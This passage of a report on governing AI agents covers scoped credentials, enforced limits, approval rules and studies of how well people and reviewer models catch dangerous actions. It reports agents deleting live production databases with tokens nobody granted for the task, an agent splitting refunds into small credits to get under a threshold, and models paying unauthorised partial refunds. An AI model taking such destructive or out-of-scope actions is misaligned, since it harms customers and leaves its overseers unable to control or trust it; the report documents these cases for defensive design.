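| Spending and rate limits | No help, because one request was enough | Little help, because a few commands can empty a database |

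The table is based on hindsight. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found only incident reports and single organisations' accounts to support the containment practices it recommends, and no controlled comparisons. But several entries need little evidence. For example, a request to delete a volume will fail if its token doesn't allow that.

Both hosting companies have since changed their defaults. Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API and now also delays deleting backups. According to Replit's documentation, a published app now gets its own production database, separate from its development database.

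Separating the systems works only if the credentials are separate too. The agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment but still found a key to the live one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, mistook a live database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

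### Giving the agent fewer permissions

A least-privilege credential allows only what the task needs, but many products make a broader one easier to set up. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares the database setups in vendors' quick-start guides with setups that restrict the agent. For most of the systems, the guide gives the agent a superuser account, which has every permission. In some, the database doesn't check who is connecting.

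The software that connects agents to databases has the same problem. *MAP* (2026) examines 254 such public projects to find out how often they request more rights than their code uses. One recommends a superuser account although it only reads three tables. In a demonstration, the researchers gave an administrator's credential to a connector meant only for reading reports. The connector answered an ordinary query correctly, then passed on an administrative command that made the database delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database checked only what the credential allowed, so it could not detect that the connector was supposed to be read-only.

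A narrower credential can still allow a lot of damage. The restricted accounts in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* can change data only in the application's own part of the database. That is an improvement, but an account that needs to delete one row can often delete all of them. In two trials on Redis, one of the paper's database systems, the agent lost data even with the restricted account.

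The PocketOS case also suggests that limiting where a token works may not be enough. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but he accepted that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to choose. A staging-only token would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS needed its token to manage domains, presumably for the live service. Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on which operations a project or environment token can perform, so a token confined to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

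The agent also used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own server, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's disk. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an agent with those tools and a command line could still find an old token in another file. The team also has to remove other credentials from the machine, or run the agent on one that has none.

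Companies can't rely on incidents to find excessive access, because it often causes no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals for their coding agents and kept production credentials on the same machines. Two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Nothing in the setup would have stopped them from deleting important tables, but both tables happened to be temporary ones that the developers had just made, so nothing important was lost and the organisation didn't treat the deletions as security incidents.

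### Why a written instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

Both agents had written rules that should have stopped them. The model reads a rule in a prompt as text, along with the task, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. All of this affects what it produces next, and the rule may not affect it enough. If the model still produces a request to delete something, the surrounding program sends it. A limit enforced in software applies after the request is sent, so a refund tool with a $50 limit rejects a request for $5,000 no matter what the model has read or written.

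A written rule also leaves the model to work out whether the rule applies. One rule the PocketOS agent quoted in its apology prohibits destructive Git commands, but deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. Most people would see that the same caution applies, but an agent may not make the connection, or may wrongly believe that the volume holds only test data. Abdelwahab observes that agents often don't distinguish staging from production. A token that works only in staging protects the live data even when the agent has confused the two.

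These incidents don't show how often written rules fail, because people don't post about the times an agent follows them. Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover situations that nobody has built a limit for, and an agent that usually follows them will run into the hard limits less often. But Crane is right that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

Enforced limits can fail too. According to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025 that there was a serious bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to stop the agent from making changes until the user approves. A limit may also cover only one route to an action, as Railway's 48-hour delay did. Prisma's database tools block the most destructive commands from an agent until a person consents, but this helps only if the command goes through Prisma and the software recognises that an agent is sending it. Removing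 the database account's permission to run those commands blocks them by every route that uses that account.

Governments have given similar advice. A week after the PocketOS deletion, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). TinyFish quotes the guidance's advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

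### Limits for the billing agent

The fictional scheduling company could enforce these limits in its tools and credentials:

- **Refunds:** at most $50 for any one customer in a month, and $1,000 across all customers in any 60 minutes. The $60 refund from the first example would go to an employee.
- **Cancellations:** only at the end of the billing period, and at most 20 an hour. The six-hour fault that scheduled 3,000 cancellations could then schedule only 120.
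- **Replies:** only to the email address on the account that the complaint concerns, with no copies to anyone else.
- **Look-ups:** only that customer's account, so that one confused case can't expose other people's data.
- **Account deletion:** no permission at all. The agent can ask an employee to do it.
- **Backups:** a daily copy with another provider, under a password that isn't stored anywhere the agent can read.
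- **Testing:** a separate system with invented customers and its own credentials.

The team should then try to break each limit with the agent's own credentials. It can request a $51 refund, schedule a 21st cancellation within an hour, look up a stranger's account and try to delete a test customer. It should make these requests without going through the model, because a refusal from the model wouldn't show whether the software would have blocked the request.

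## Deciding which actions may run without approval

The billing agent's limits restrict what it can do, but the team still has to decide which of the permitted actions it may take without approval. For example, a $45 refund is under the $50 limit, but an employee could still check it before the money moves. The team sets a rule for each type of action in advance so that the software can apply it at any hour.

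### Five ways to treat an action

At the loosest setting, the agent acts and the software logs what it did. This suits look-ups and drafts. The next setting also notifies someone, such as a support manager who gets a daily list of refunds. A notification is useful only if its reader can still do something about a mistake, so this setting suits actions that an employee can reverse or whose cost the company can absorb.

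An undo window delays an action for a set time, then lets it run unless someone cancels it, whereas an approval gate blocks the action until someone approves it. Holding every email for ten minutes therefore achieves little at 3 a.m., when no employee is awake to cancel one. A window works better if the person affected is told about the pending action. A customer who never asked to end her subscription, for example, has good reason to answer an email saying it is about to end.

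The strictest setting is a ban, which leaves the action to employees. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends requiring more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each of their reversibility classes. The agent acts freely at R0, acts and then notifies at R1, asks or draws on a pre-approved budget at R2, and asks every time at R3. It never takes an R4 action on its own, though a person may authorise one. This policy is too strict for the billing agent, because every sent reply is R4 and a person would have to authorise even a note that an invoice is due on the third.

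### The order of checks

The software needs a fixed order for applying its rules, because one request can match several. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order, in which the software first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then runs whatever a rule allows, and sends the rest to a person. The software company Docker gives the same order in *Permissions*, the documentation for its agent tool.

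Claude Code checks rules in a different order, according to Anthropic. It first checks the rules that forbid an action, then those that require asking, then those that allow it. The order matters when rules overlap. Suppose a team allows refunds in general but adds a rule to ask about refunds over $50. A $300 refund matches both rules, so it goes through under Docker's order but waits for a person's approval under Claude Code's. If the team instead asks about all refunds and allows those under $50, Claude Code's order holds every refund for approval, while Docker's lets the small ones through. A team should test overlapping rules with real requests before relying on them.

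An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask for approval. For unattended runs, Docker offers a mode that allows calls it recognises as safe and refuses any other call that no rule covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a rule engine for agents that refuses any request no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it. In an AWS example, a refund agent may issue only refunds below $500.

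Rules can miss an action that takes an unexpected form. Anthropic warns that a ban on commands beginning "git push" won't stop the same command with an extra option in the middle. Narrow tools reduce this problem, but an agent may still be able to pay out money through more than one of them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a support agent that gets around a refund threshold by issuing several small credits. Its remedy is to require approval for any action that pays out value, whichever tool the agent uses. If the scheduling company later adds a tool for account credits, those credits should count towards the same $50 limit as refunds.

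A permitted action can also be the wrong one. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an operator asked for a $1,200 refund, which was over the agent's limit. The agent was supposed to pass the request to a person and pay nothing. A Qwen model instead issued a $500 refund in seven trials, and a Ministral model did so in two, although the customer had not agreed to a partial payment. The billing agent could make the same mistake by paying $50 towards a disputed $60. The team can prevent this by having the refund tool reject any amount that doesn't match a whole charge on the account.

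### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can edit the rules can remove every approval requirement, so the agent must not be able to edit them, and the team that builds the agent shouldn't be the only one that can. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes rules kept outside the agent's code, where security, compliance and operations staff can set them. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can set rules that users can't override.

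Both Docker and Claude Code make it easier to tighten rules than to loosen them. If any settings file forbids an action, a permission in another file can't override the ban. The billing team could copy this by letting any support employee suspend refunds but letting only a named manager raise the refund limit.

Approval screens can make it easy to confuse approving one action with changing a rule. Many of Claude Code's prompts include the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a permission for later. A billing employee who clicked a similar option on a $40 refund might unknowingly approve next month's refunds too. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises limiting each lasting permission to a specific command, kind of input or resource, keeping it revocable, and never approving a whole type of action without such limits.

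### Five criteria for the decision

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how independently an AI system may act. Its examples come from software security, but the criteria also work for billing.

| Criterion | Question | The billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | How severe is the harm if the action is wrong? | A wrong invoice date is a nuisance, but a deleted account destroys a customer's schedule |
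| Reversibility | Can someone undo it, and how quickly? | A scheduled cancellation is easy to reverse, while a sent reply is final |
| Time pressure | Must the decision come sooner than a competent person could review it? | No, a refund can wait until morning |
| Independent checking | Can something other than the acting model check the result? | Software can compare two charges but can't judge whether an apology is deserved |
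| Hostile input | Could an attacker shape what the agent reads? | Yes, since anyone can write a complaint |

Ghanem calls reversibility the most important of the five. A system may act with full autonomy only if the action is easy to undo, has minor consequences, can be independently checked and is safe from hostile input. If exactly one of these conditions fails, the system may act within limits set by an accountable person, while someone audits a sample and can step in. It may also act this way when a decision can't wait for a person, provided the action is reversible or independently checkable, as with blocking a suspicious login for an hour.

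When there is time for a proper review, a person must approve actions that are serious or hard to undo. If nothing independent can check the result, and the action is serious or open to hostile input, the system should only advise.

These rules are strict enough that the billing agent would mostly go back to giving advice. Scheduling a cancellation fails only the hostile-input test, so the agent may do it within limits. A refund also fails the reversibility test and isn't urgent, so it needs approval. A freely written reply is hard to check and responds to a stranger's message, so the agent should only draft it.

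The company could soften this result, since Ghanem lets each organisation define "high" and "low". Ghanem also warns that asking people to approve many actions can catch fewer mistakes than auditing a sample of well-limited ones. But the criteria don't weigh the size of a likely loss against the cost of preventing it, which matters a lot when most losses are under $50.

### Two sets of tiers in practice

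*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of AWS's reliability guidance, sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, medium-risk actions run with a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval.

The security guidance, AGENTSEC04-BP02, is stricter: the agent can read freely, but by default even a low-risk change needs one reviewer's approval. Financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. A scheduled cancellation could therefore run without approval under the reliability page but would need a reviewer under the security page. If the billing team followed the security page literally, an employee would have to approve every consequential action, although the same page warns that reviewing everything produces "rubber-stamp approvals".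 The team has to use its own numbers to choose between the two pages.

According to both pages, reviewers should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences, and a request that nobody answers in time should go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. The security page adds that fixed rules should set each request's risk level, because a model that reads the same hostile message as the agent could be misled in the same way.

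PegasusAI Studio, which scientists use to build and run large computations on shared computers, has three approval settings for its agent (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, *Pegasus AI Studio*, 2026). In "assist", the agent only proposes changes. In "approve", the default, it acts but asks about riskier steps. In "autopilot", it never asks. Reading logs and documentation needs no permission, which keeps troubleshooting fast. The agent may also edit files in the user's own project and data folders.

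The developers always require approval for writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change the agent's own permission settings. This exception is useful because an edit to a settings file is small and easy to reverse. A scheme based only on impact and reversibility could allow the edit, and the agent might then stop asking for approval at all. The billing agent's equivalent would be a tool that changes a customer's email address. The change is minor, but the agent may send replies only to the address on the account, so changing that address would let it write to anyone.

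Starting a computation also always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues don't give a separate reason for this rule, but a possible one is that a computation uses shared machines under the user's name. Before moving any class of action to autopilot, they want evidence that the agent can carry it out reliably without correction, and they have not moved any yet. So far, the system's main users have been its own developers and collaborators who know the underlying software. Their experience shows that the settings work, but not that they are the best ones for a wider public.

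### A cost rule for approval gates

The team can calculate when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review.

Without a review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With one, the company pays for the review and still suffers the mistakes that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is cheaper when

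c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

**p × d × L > c**

The left side is the average loss a review prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

The idea is much older than AI agents. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) traces it to work on the value of information and applies it to a robot that can either attempt a repair or first ask a person for help. With the paper's example costs, a robot that diagnoses 40% of faults correctly should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. At 80% accuracy, it should act, because the expected cost is 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting.

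Suppose that 1% of the billing agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and each review costs $0.50 (two minutes' work at $15 an hour).

| Action | Loss if wrong | Loss prevented per review | With a perfect reviewer | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund | $40 | $0.20 | $0.40 | No, even with a perfect reviewer |
| $300 refund | $300 | $1.50 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Account deletion | $2,000 | $10.00 | $20.00 | Yes |

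The break-even loss is c ÷ (p × d), or $100. The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and the next section covers what researchers have measured. The same formula applies to a reviewer model, with its own catch rate and cost.

Whether an action needs approval depends heavily on the error rate. In the report's first example, the model misread 4% of complaints and employees caught 80% of those mistakes. At those rates, reviewing a $60 refund prevents an average loss of $1.92, which is well above the cost of the review. The team can drop the review only after making the agent more accurate, for instance by correcting its mistakes with customers who have two workspaces.

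Reviewers also block some correct actions, and the basic formula doesn't include the cost of these mistakes. Suppose they wrongly block 2% of correct refunds, and each mistake costs $10 in extra work and annoyance. This adds about $0.20 to the cost of a review and raises the break-even loss from $100 to about $140.

### Where the cost rule goes wrong

The team may not know *p*. If it checks a number of cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. Lonkar gives this "rule of three" for independent cases. So 150 refunds without a mistake show only that the rate is probably below 2%. To show that fewer than one deletion in 10,000 goes wrong, the team would need 30,000 deletions without an error, which would take about 115 years at five deletions a week.

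An average error rate can also hide a group of cases where the agent does badly. Suppose the agent is wrong about 1% of refunds overall but 30% of refunds for customers with two workspaces. Reviewing a $40 refund in that group prevents a loss of $6 on average, so those cases should go to an employee even if the others don't. Attackers make the average even less useful. If someone finds a message that reliably produces a refund, the error rate for that person's messages is close to 100%, and the company can't use its past figures to predict how many such messages will arrive.

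The formula treats each action separately, but one mistake can lead to another. If the agent wrongly tells a customer in March that the company double-charged her, the agent may read that message in April as evidence for another refund. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by increasing the harm from each unreviewed action as the share of unreviewed actions grows. In its example, the initial harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, so under the formula no actions would be reviewed. When errors can spread, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. That fraction depends on an assumed rate of spread, but the possibility of spread is a good reason to keep checking a sample of refunds.

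Averages also hide rare disasters. Suppose one refund in ten million triggers a fault that costs $2 million, which is more than the company has. The expected loss is $0.20 per refund, so a reviewer who catches half of these faults saves only $0.10 per refund. A $0.50 review is therefore not worthwhile under the formula, even though the fault would bankrupt the company. Reviewing every refund would still let half of the faults through. A cap of $1,000 an hour is better because it limits the loss whatever its cause.

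*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends setting a hard limit on what a customer-facing agent may do alone and sending larger actions to a person. AWS supports rules that keep a running total within a session, but those rules wouldn't be enough to enforce an hourly cap if the agent handled each complaint in a new session.

Some losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk. If the agent wrongly cancels a clinic's scheduling software, the company loses perhaps $60 a month, while the clinic may lose a day of appointments and its patients may miss treatment. The company should include those losses in *L*, but the patients would still bear the risk and get none of the savings from skipping the review. When other people could suffer serious harm, the team should require approval or ban the action, even if the formula supports skipping review.

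Finally, a person should make some decisions regardless of cost. A customer who asks to leave a contract because her business partner has died may reasonably expect a human to read her message, even if the agent would reach the same answer. A law or a bank's contract may also require human approval. But legal responsibility doesn't always require a person to approve each action. Ghanem argues that people must decide what the system is for, answer for its results and be able to stop it, and that they can do this without approving individual actions.

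### When to ban an action instead of reviewing it

The cost rule compares an agent with a reviewer to an agent without one, and leaves out the option of having an employee do the job. For account deletions, that option is cheaper. A reviewed deletion costs $10.50, including $0.50 for the review and $10 in expected losses from mistakes the reviewer misses. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to delete an account by hand, which costs $1.25, and makes a mistake once in 1,000 deletions, which adds $2 in expected losses, for a total of $3.25. With only a few deletions a week, the company would save almost nothing by automating them.

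Banning an agent from an action makes sense when a mistake would be severe, the action is rare, and people do it more reliably than the agent. For a common action, changing the tool so that mistakes cost less is usually better. With a 30-day delay before deletion, most mistakes would cost far less than $2,000, and the team could redo its calculation.

### The completed rules for the billing agent

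The table below applies these choices to the agent's six tool calls, again with two rows for cancellation.

| Action | Standing rule | What the software checks first | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | Run and log | The account is the one the complaint concerns | Block |
| Draft a reply | Run and log | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Send a reply | Run and log | The reply uses an approved template, filled in from account records, and goes to the address on the account | Ask first, but block any other address |
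| Issue a refund | Run and notify the support manager | The customer has two identical charges for the same workspace and billing period; the refund equals one of them; she gets no more than $50 a month; total refunds stay within $1,000 in any 60 minutes | An employee decides and issues any refund; at the hourly cap, the software also stops further refunds and alerts someone |
| Cancel at period end | Run after an undo window, which lasts until the period ends | The customer asked from her account's address; at least three days remain; the agent has scheduled fewer than 20 cancellations in the past hour | Ask first; at the hourly cap, stop and alert someone |
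| Cancel immediately | Never run | The agent's tool doesn't offer this option | An employee does it |
| Delete an account | Never run | The agent has no permission | An employee does it |

The $50 refund limit is lower than the $100 break-even point because the team isn't sure that the agent's error rate is 1%. If the true rate were 2%, the break-even point would be $50. If regular checks show a rate above 2%, all refunds should go back to an employee.

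A sent reply can't be taken back, but a mistake in a routine one costs little. If a wrong invoice date costs the company $5 in follow-up work, and review catches one in every 200 replies, each review saves an average of 2.5 cents. Templates limit the agent to statements that the software can check against the account. Any reply that the agent writes freely, including one that admits fault or offers money, needs an employee's approval.

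When the software schedules a cancellation, it immediately emails the customer a link to keep her subscription. Telling her makes the action harder to undo completely, but she is the person most likely to notice a mistake, and she has at least three days to do so.

If 380 of the 500 weekly complaints pass these checks, employees review the other 120. At two minutes each, that takes four hours a week instead of nearly 17.

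## Whether people catch mistakes when asked to approve

The calculation for the $300 refund assumed that a reviewer catches half of the agent's mistakes. When Anthropic tested 1,053 people in 2026, they caught about one in seven.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The company hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

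Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate model reviews each action (the next section covers how such models work). Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. The other 110 got past both. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and had answered the same way, they would have caught 5% of them.

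People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start.

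The testers had no stake in the code. Someone who approves a destructive command in a practice environment may reasonably think that nothing there matters, and would take more care with her own company's database. But people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its paid plans. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which auto mode is designed to block, so the comparison favoured auto mode. It didn't measure false alarms either, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode would have let 11% of the dangerous commands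 through.

These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but the earlier assumption would hold only if the figure were badly wrong. Even if people with a real stake caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

### Inattention or a different kind of attention

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use, and suspects that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show whether they do, because if 1% of requests should be denied, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% and someone who never reads the prompts would approve 100%.

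Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read plans and are willing to say no. But users probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted the work done differently, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans people would catch.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of those rules cover programs such as Python, which an agent can use to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

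Anthropic had given a more hopeful account in its February study of autonomy. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the share is over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it goes wrong. If they had stopped paying attention, interruptions should have fallen.

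Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises several of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. New users approve every step by default, so they have less reason to interrupt. People also interrupt mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a harmful action isn't among the reasons listed.

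An independent study has evidence for both accounts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

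But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works. They were describing their own habits and probably overstated how careful they are. Anthropic's testers were different people, but they also saw the kind of request that deserves a closer look, and six out of seven approved it.

The two accounts are compatible, because someone who no longer reads prompts may still notice that the work is heading in the wrong direction. For the billing team, watching can replace approval when a fault schedules 3,000 cancellations over six hours, as long as someone is awake to see it. It can't replace approval for a single $300 refund, which goes out within a second, before anyone can interrupt. The team also can't test a reply to a customer before it goes out, as programmers can test code, unless the company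 adds a testing stage.

### When people write the rules themselves

Since attention fades, it might help to have people decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One example was buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

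One group approved or denied each action. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. In a third group, a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the person to decide, including all seven cases of overreach.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, those helped by the model blocked 53.9%, and those with standing rules blocked about 40%. After statistical adjustment, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the standing-rules group and the model-assisted group was less certain and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

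The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, people were prompted about 199 instances of overreach and approved 133. Only 15 instances went through automatically under an "allow" rule.

| Overreach | Approval rate among people asked about every action | Approval rate among people who had chosen "ask" |
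|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

Part of this difference arises because people who chose "never" for private messages weren't prompted about them, so the people who saw those prompts were more permissive. But this can't explain all of it. Counting every instance of overreach, including those a "never" rule blocked, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action.

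Yan's experiment can't show why people approved more after writing rules. They may have felt already protected by the rules and treated the prompt as a formality. In 56 cases, a person had said before the simulated day that the agent should never take a particular action, then set an "ask" rule that covered it. When prompted, people approved the action in 24 of those cases.

No real money or data was at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited some of the group with rules later, without random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger (25 points) among the people recruited before then. "Ask" was also often a sensible choice. For example, a rule about spending money covered both the lounge pass and an airport ride the user had requested, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both.

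That defence is weaker for private information. In that category, 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked them without affecting the day's tasks. People couldn't have known this when they set the rule, but a company writing rules for its own agent can look through past cases first. It should use "ask" only where the right answer varies.

### The $300 refund with a lower catch rate

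Yan's participants had no software background, but they blocked a share of bad actions more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. Their task was easier. They read descriptions in everyday language, saw at most 18 prompts, and were often reminded that the agent could be wrong, because seven of the 18 actions were overreach. A billing employee who sees one mistake in every 100 requests is closer to Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous command during routine work.

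With the same 1% error rate and $0.50 review as before, the cost rule gives these results for the $300 refund.

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Loss prevented per review | Worth $0.50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan's participants, approving every action | $1.79 | Yes |
| 50% | The earlier assumption | $1.50 | Yes |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | $0.51 | Barely |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers overall | $0.41 | No |
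| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $0.15 | No |

If reviewers catch only 13.6% of mistakes, the approval gate costs more than it saves, and the smallest loss that would justify a review rises from $100 to about $370. This is only an illustration, because the 13.6% comes from coding, not refunds. A support employee works for the company that would lose the money, understands refunds, and reads an amount and a name instead of a line of code. She may do much better than the testers, but the team has to measure this before relying on it.

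The calculation also assumes that the employee spends two minutes on each request, which seems unlikely given such a low catch rate. If she clicks "approve" after five seconds, the review costs about two cents and still prevents $0.41 of losses, so even a careless review can be worth having. The danger is that the company will think the review is careful and raise the refund limit as a result.

A low catch rate also makes the agent look better than it is. If 4% of its refund requests are wrong and employees catch 13.6% of those, they reject about 0.5% of all requests. A manager who treats the rejection rate as the error rate will think the agent makes about one-seventh as many mistakes as it does. At that catch rate, employees would notice fewer than three of the 20 complaints that the model misreads each week.

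### Asking less often

The simplest improvement is to ask people to review only cases where they are likely to find a mistake. The billing team's rules already send employees the 120 of 500 weekly complaints that fail a software check. If 10% of those contain a mistake, reviewing a $300 refund prevents an average loss of $4.08, even if employees catch only 13.6% of mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that fewer prompts also keep people more attentive. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, and the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described clicking through them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer's attention as limited, so beyond some point, asking for approval more often gives less protection. But Turan simulated the reviewers' fatigue and names a study of real reviewers as the next step.

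Yan's result shows why a design shouldn't be judged by its prompt count. The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but people approved more of the overreach. The rules also saved little time. People with rules took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent setting them, and those who had to approve each action took 142, a difference that could easily be chance. The best way to remove prompts is to settle the routine cases properly, as the billing agent's software does when it compares two charges.

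### Approving a plan

An approval can cover a whole plan instead of one step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent that prompts users to approve its plan and later the finished code. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

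For a disputed charge, the billing agent might propose a plan to refund one payment of $300, leave the subscription alone and send the standard refund message. An employee can judge this plan more easily than three separate requests because she sees their combined effect. The 39% rejection rate is the main evidence that people engage with plans, though none of these studies measured how many bad plans they catch.

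Approving a plan protects the company only if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. The software should therefore restrict the agent to the approved accounts, amounts and messages, and send anything else back for a new decision. Employees should also be able to correct a plan, because someone in a hurry may approve one that is nearly right if the only choices are yes and no.

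### Stating the effect in plain words

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on the wording of prompts. In one of its examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

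In one study, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's limits. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
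| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with 20 people per screen, that difference could be chance. For violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 whether or not the screen stated the combined effect.

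The better screens also led people to refuse more good requests, which matters when most requests are good. Suppose the billing team replaced the short description with the fullest screen and saw the same changes in catch and refusal rates. On a $300 refund with a 1% error rate, the higher catch rate would prevent another $0.92 of losses per request. The extra 17 seconds would cost about $0.07, and refusing six more good requests in every 100, at the earlier figure of $10 each, would cost about $0.58. The net gain would be only about $0.27 per request.

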